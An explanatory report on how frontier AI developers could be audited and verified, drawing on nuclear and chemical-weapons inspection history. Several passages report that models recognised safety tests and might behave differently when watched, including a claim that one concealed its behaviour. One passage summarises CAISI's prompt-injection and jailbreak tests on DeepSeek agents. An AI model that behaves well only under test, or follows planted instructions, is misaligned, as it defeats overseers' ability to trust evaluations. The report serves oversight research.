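Sampling is not enough against a dishonest company, as the table shows. Suppose a company lists 400 internal systems, five of which have a serious flaw, and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the five is about 23 per cent, or about 76 per cent if the auditor examines 100. But if the company left a system off the list, the auditor cannot pick it, however large the sample. To find that system, the auditor has to account for all of the company's compute.

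Brundage and colleagues call the very high level "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary for verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They judged it infeasible in January 2026 and guessed that it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. That is little for a company that spends billions on computing, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge that the cheaper audits can rule out little.

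### Models that recognise a test

Even when auditors have good access, a test only shows what a model did in that test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about other settings from the results (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), evaluators once treated models as chatbots that answer questions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate a whole system or several agents working together instead of a single model.

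A model that recognises a test is harder to audit, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes an attempt by Apollo Research to assess the model. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in early tests, but the model often said that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore expected to learn little without much more work and gave no formal assessment.

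The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported in 2026 that it had found no confirmed sabotage when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. However, two Claude models could tell test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to. The results are therefore consistent with either a well-behaved model or one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

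Callahan (2026) makes a stronger claim in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, a commentary on the news site Forkast. Callahan says that Apollo, METR and the UK institute all found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasoned about safety tests and concealed its behaviour in them. The account is second-hand, and a model that mentions a test in its reasoning hasn't necessarily hidden anything.

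Auditors with deeper access can partly check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. If they can read the chain of thought, they can count how often the model mentions a test. With white-box access, they can also suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Auditors who have only the public interface can't run this experiment.

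### Who can require an audit

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these do not settle whether a developer complies, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission decides when to use these powers, and the Act does not require a yearly audit of every developer.

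Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must also receive all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

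Law firms differ on how much the Illinois auditor has to check. Skadden says the audit covers compliance with the law's obligations generally, as well as the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with one section, which requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has an adequate framework on paper and follows it, so a company with unambitious safety rules might pass every year.

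California passed two laws on auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to the California State Senate. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. These laws could make audits better and easier to compare. They could also make it easier to require audits later, since a state can hardly do so before competent auditors exist.

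China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a government filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire somebody else. Under technical guidance from 2024, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The guidance covers discrimination and privacy as well as political content such as inciting subversion of the state. Officials can also inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. The Chinese government can therefore learn a good deal about what a Chinese developer does, but the filing focuses on what a chatbot might tell the public.

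### What American developers have agreed to

No US federal law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks them for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, leads tests of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI under an agreement with them, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The framework for reviews under the June order was confidential, and in September advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

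On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Each company undertakes to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore each report a successful audit after quite different examinations.

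The White House and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI said their companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside staff with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried about trade secrets reaching their rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI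 said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

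OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, is sending six people for four months to test claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

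Small teams and commercial ties are further problems. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because reading its internal documents would take up most of their time. Six people with internal access can still learn things that outside testers cannot, however many there are. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against combining the roles of evaluator and commercial partner.

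### Projects that these audits do not reach

In practice, each of these laws is hard to enforce abroad. The European Commission can fine an American or Chinese company or keep its model out of the EU market, but it can't enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou without permission. If the company sells nothing in Europe, the Commission has little power over it.

Domestic rules can also miss models that a company uses only internally. According to the AI Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. China's generative AI rules do not cover companies and research institutes that don't offer the service to the public. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers' frameworks to address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's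 *IL SB0315* (2026). Embedded evaluators can also examine internal models while the company lets them stay.

Independent audits mostly do not reach military and intelligence projects. The AI Act exempts them, and the Illinois law's exclusions include "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. To examine a model on a classified network, an auditor would usually need a security clearance, and the government that grants the clearance could also decide what the auditor may publish.

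A frontier project run by a government would be even harder to reach. If the United States trained a model in a national laboratory and kept it for official use, the accord would not cover it, because the accord addresses companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Illinois could not send in an auditor, because under the US Constitution a state generally can't regulate federal operations without the consent of Congress. The European Commission would have no product on its market to investigate. A similar laboratory in China would have no public service to file.

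Governments can examine their own AI projects. Congress can question an American agency and send its own auditors, and the president could order CAISI to test the agency's model. Some of these examiners are independent of the people who run the project, but they all belong to the same state, so a rival government would have reason to doubt a report that found no problems.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed building international oversight on domestic regulation. An international agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and states without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. The import restriction might give a government a reason to open its projects to inspection, but a state that makes its own chips would face less pressure. The agency would also still need permission to enter a military laboratory.

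### Testing another country's models without asking

Outsiders don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. CAISI tested three such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published the results in September 2025. It downloaded the weights, ran the models on its own servers, and compared them with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

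The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

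The obvious objection is that the US government was evaluating a rival country's models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is partly a political question. A company that hosts its own model can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks, so some of the difference in safety may come from how people get the model.

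These objections don't show that the results were wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek weights and rerun the public tests, although nobody outside can repeat the private ones. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for replicable third-party tests so that nobody has to take a developer's word. A good next step would be for a Chinese institute and CAISI to run the same public tests on the same models and compare scores.

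Chinese testers cannot examine the weights of most leading American models, because these models are available only through their developers' own services. Testers can put questions to them if they can get an account. CAISI had DeepSeek's weights because the company chose to publish them, but it learned nothing from them about models that DeepSeek had trained and not released, or about any project that the Chinese government runs itself.

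## How nuclear safeguards work and how states have avoided them

Nuclear energy offers the longest record of international inspectors checking what states do with a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards.

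*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures. Yet nine states now have nuclear weapons, four of them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several others came close to getting them.

### From declaration to referral

Inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium, because getting enough of either in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are fairly rare and radioactive. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it.

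A state first declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. It also sends the IAEA their designs, and inspectors compare these with the actual buildings during and after construction. The operators then keep accounts of their material. For each area of a plant, inspectors check that

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

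is close to zero. It is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs, so a yearly balance could not reveal a theft of 8 kg.

That figure of 8 kg is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures allow for losses in processing. Baker reports that critics think they are two to eight times too high.

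The IAEA also sets a maximum time between the diversion of material and its detection, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The limit is about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. An advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group. Critics say that modern centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, have made the longer limits outdated.

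Inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories, but they do not have to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.5 kg of plutonium in each. An operator would have to empty 16 cans to get a significant quantity (8 kg). If inspectors weigh n cans at random, the chance of missing all 16 is about (1 − n/1,000)¹⁶, so weighing 134 cans gives a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. The operator could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 160 cans, which a quick weighing might miss. But because more cans would be light, inspectors would need to measure only 15 precisely to have about the same chance of finding one. Inspectors therefore make rough checks on many containers and precise checks on a few.

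Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals that show tampering and on its own cameras. If a seal is intact, the last measurement of the material behind it is still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and if inspectors lose it, they have to measure all the material again.

Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared nuclear work. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows whether the uranium was enriched, and by how much. These particles are very hard to remove completely from a building.

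The IAEA made over 3,000 inspections at more than 1,300 sites in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million. Each year it reports its conclusions about each group of countries. If it cannot explain a discrepancy, it asks the state for more information or access. The 35 countries on its Board of Governors can then find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. They can do this if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted, even without proof of diversion. Baker notes that, in practice, the IAEA seems to refer states only when there is fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

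Some nuclear activity lawfully stays outside safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection and keep their military ones closed. Other parties may withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. Australia and Brazil both plan nuclear-powered submarines and have been discussing the arrangements with the IAEA. States with very little material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine checks. The IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, and it no longer draws conclusions about states that still use it.

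### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared reactors and stores. After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with calutrons, large magnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War. Some of the work went on at the Tuwaitha research centre, near buildings that inspectors visited regularly, but they didn't find the programme in about nine years.

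In November 1990, IAEA inspectors counted the uranium fuel that Iraq had declared and correctly found that it was still there. Iraq's secret programme used other uranium in other buildings, and inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could in theory ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no evidence on which to base a request.

According to Baker, experts think the negotiators of the original system left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought few states could build a complete secret fuel cycle. Iraq's secret nuclear program showed that both assumptions were wrong.

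Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed its enrichment programme. In April 1991 the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector and American intelligence pointed inspectors towards the calutrons, and in June they photographed trucks carrying the machines away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to the programme, and the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance. The IAEA then spent years removing nuclear material and destroying equipment.

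In 2003, national intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA, whose inspectors had much better access than in the 1980s, reported that March that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted it.

### The Additional Protocol

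In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that does so reports more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. The IAEA can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. It can also take environmental samples at almost any other location, although a state that cannot provide access may try to meet the IAEA's request at a nearby location or by other means.

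Even with these powers, the IAEA has too few leads. Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding secret facilities. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to take samples, which provide evidence that other countries are more likely to trust than an intelligence agency's word.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to the IAEA. Even where the protocol is in force, the IAEA often can't quickly conclude that a state has no hidden programme. Energy Jobline (2025) reported that, for 2024, the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 states with the protocol and was still evaluating 61 others. For 31 states without the protocol, it could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

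### Syria's reactor

Syria, another NPT party, had no Additional Protocol when it started building a reactor in the desert at Dair Alzour, around 2001. The building looked ordinary from above, and the IAEA didn't know about it. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the building and shared them with the United States. Israel bombed the building in September 2007 without telling the IAEA first, and the United States published its evidence in April 2008.

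By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up another building. They still found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Inspectors also used purchasing records. According to Baker, Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed a different purpose, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

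In May 2011, almost four years after the attack, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria did not cooperate fully with the investigation until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. All three have let the IAEA check particular facilities or materials, often because a foreign supplier required it. These checks do not cover the rest of their programmes.

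India objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates, because it recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which fought a war with India in 1962 and first tested a bomb in 1964, could therefore keep its weapons, while India would have had to give up the option of building its own. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and provided no inspectors to check their progress. Indian governments have said that they would accept disarmament on equal terms.

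The argument is right about the treaty's terms. The treaty's defenders reply that any treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 had to deal with the states that already had them, and that more than 180 countries accepted the bargain in return for security and help with nuclear energy. But that gives India no reason to regard the cut-off date as fair, and India had no duty to accept it.

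In May 1974 India tested a device that it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, without IAEA inspections. India announced the test, and seismic stations abroad recorded it. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. India tested again in May 1998, and American intelligence missed the preparations. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them by 2001. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to resume nuclear trade with India if it put its civilian plants under safeguards, and India kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

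Western intelligence agencies knew much more about Pakistan. By the late 1970s they had learned that it was buying centrifuge parts abroad, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it wanted Pakistan's help. Through 1989, American presidents certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. They stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, two weeks after India.

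American spy planes photographed Israel's reactor site at Dimona in 1958, and the United States worked out its purpose by 1960. Israel said the reactor was for peaceful research and let American scientists visit several times between 1961 and 1969, but they never found the underground plant that separated plutonium. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in the late 1960s that Israel had the bomb or was very close to it, and President Nixon stopped pressing for visits. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

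### North Korea's false declaration and withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant and found within months that the declaration was false.

Inspectors dated North Korea's plutonium by its radioactive decay. Separated plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which slowly turns into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when somebody last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore probably separated more plutonium than it admitted, though the samples could not show how much.

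In early 1993 American satellite pictures suggested that two sites near the plant held hidden nuclear waste, which could have settled the question. The IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors, and the IAEA kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal.

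The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a second, secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It claimed that only one day remained of the notice period from its first announcement, and governments still disagree about whether that claim was valid. It then separated the plutonium from the fuel rods. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors detected the false declaration.

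### Iran

Iran, an NPT party, had worked secretly on centrifuges since 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and inspectors visited it in February 2003. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. When Iran did not stop enrichment, the council imposed sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

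The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions on Iran. In return, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, admitted inspectors to more sites and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops.

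Meanwhile, inspectors were investigating Iran's older nuclear work. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents and publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran. Iran had emptied the warehouse before inspectors took samples there in February 2019, but the samples contained uranium particles. Inspectors later found uranium particles at two more undeclared sites. The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment in the warehouse from 2009 to 2018.

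On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these undeclared materials and activities was non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The older UN sanctions returned in September. An agreement that month on bringing inspectors back lasted until 20 November, when Iran ended it after a critical Board resolution. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026.

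The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent just before the first attacks. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich it further before making weapons. The IAEA can't say how much of the uranium still exists or where it is. Commercial satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

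Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. The inspectors still don't know the plant's exact location.

Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This argument has some merit, because inspectors cannot easily enter a collapsed plant and Iran has reason to fear that new information about its sites would help its enemies target them. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But the IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and Iran has also kept inspectors out of most of the sites that the 2025 attacks did not hit. According to a joint statement in the UK government's *Implementation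 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the IAEA sees no current technical or safety reason preventing access to the damaged sites.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four Western governments behind the resolution said the Board had postponed this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran time. Russia and China can veto any new measures in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

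The IAEA reported again on 13 November. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. By then the IAEA had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, though it aims to detect any diversion of such material within about one month. It therefore could not tell whether Iran had diverted any.

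### Failures to detect and failures to act

The four treaty parties hid their nuclear work for very different lengths of time, and the Security Council's response depended little on how soon the work was discovered.

| State | Secret work began | Outsiders exposed it | Security Council sanctions over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | Broader sanctions already in force since 1990 |
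| Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | None |
| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | 2006 |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 2006, restored in 2025 |

The IAEA failed to detect secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and, in the early years of its programme, Iran, even though it had inspectors in each country. Stronger search powers might have helped, which is why the Additional Protocol was created.

More inspectors would not have stopped the North Korean or Pakistani nuclear programmes. North Korea's continued mainly because other governments could not agree on an effective response. Inspectors caught its false declaration within months, using the older and weaker safeguards, but China opposed sanctions, and an attack risked a war that could have devastated South Korea. Governments also failed to act against Pakistan's programme, although the United States was pursuing its own policy there rather than enforcing a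 treaty.

Iran since 2019 is harder to classify. The IAEA found the uranium traces and reported the growing stockpile, and governments acted, but their military action also ended most of the inspections. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors find much harder to establish than the size of an enrichment plant.

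### Does Baker's finding hold up?

Baker's claim that NPT verification has had no known major failures applies only to safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. He says the older safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, so the cases of Iraq and Syria don't contradict his claim. Those of India, Pakistan and Israel don't either, because neither system covered their weapons programmes.

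He also writes that no state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT. North Korea may have done so before it withdrew in 2003. American intelligence had estimated before the withdrawal that it might already have one or two weapons, made from plutonium it had separated before inspections began, but nobody outside the country has confirmed this.

He also found that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq came close, and whether its plan counts as an attempt depends on how far a plan has to progress. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking. It hoped to build a bomb before they could respond. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The IAEA learned of the plan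 only in 1995, after the official in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

The bigger problem is that the Additional Protocol has rarely been tested. Baker cites a count of seven states that have pursued nuclear weapons as NPT parties without a recognised right to them, but only Iran is known to have done so with the protocol in operation. The IAEA had partial success there. With help from Israeli intelligence, it discovered undeclared material, but only many years after most of the work, and it never established where the contents of the warehouse went. States that plan to cheat may also avoid the protocol, in which case a clean record partly reflects which states sign up.

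Iran's conduct since 2021 does not technically contradict the finding, because Iran had stopped applying the protocol before inspectors lost track of its uranium. But a state that can stop applying the strongest checks can also keep its later violations from counting against them. For anyone relying on inspections, how long inspectors keep their access therefore matters as much as how well the checks work.

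The other systems that Baker rates highly are the inspections under American-Russian missile treaties and the sensors that monitor nuclear tests. About 300 stations around the world listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The stations were in other countries, so North Korea could not shut them down when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, less than four years before the first test.

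## How chemical, biological and missile treaties were checked, and what was missed

IAEA inspectors mainly track nuclear material. Chemical agents, germs and missiles needed other checks, and those that governments agreed on varied widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate that visits factories as well as weapons stores. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under their missile treaties, Washington and Moscow each sent their own officers to check the other's missiles.

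| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | INF Treaty and New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1997 | Since 1975 | 1988–2019 and 2011–2026 |
| Who inspects | International staff | Nobody | The other party |
| Routine access | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants | None | Declared missile bases and, under the INF Treaty, one factory on each side |
| Access to undeclared sites | Challenge inspection at any location | None; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | None; each side relies on its satellites |
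| Main known or alleged failure | Syria's hidden weapons | The Soviet weapons programme | A Russian cruise missile that Washington said was banned |

### Factory visits and challenge inspections

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. It must then destroy the weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the work. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The convention has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed.

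Most chemicals that can go into a weapon also have peaceful uses, so the convention sorts them into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can go into mustard gas or ink. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use in large amounts to make plastics. Plants that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must file a declaration, and so must many plants that make other organic chemicals.

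The host gets 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice at a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and can take samples. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as "cooperative events" that verify what a state has declared. By June 2014, the OPCW had inspected over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

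Many chemical plants are rarely inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 plants and general chemical plants, combined, to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 200 such sites can receive 13 inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive 20, an average of one per site every 50 years.

Companies and armed forces both worry that inspectors might see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention therefore allows managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see and do on site. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them. For example, an aircraft maker with a secret coating could drape the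 aircraft and let inspectors wipe the floor for traces of nerve agent. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show them another way that nothing banned happens there.

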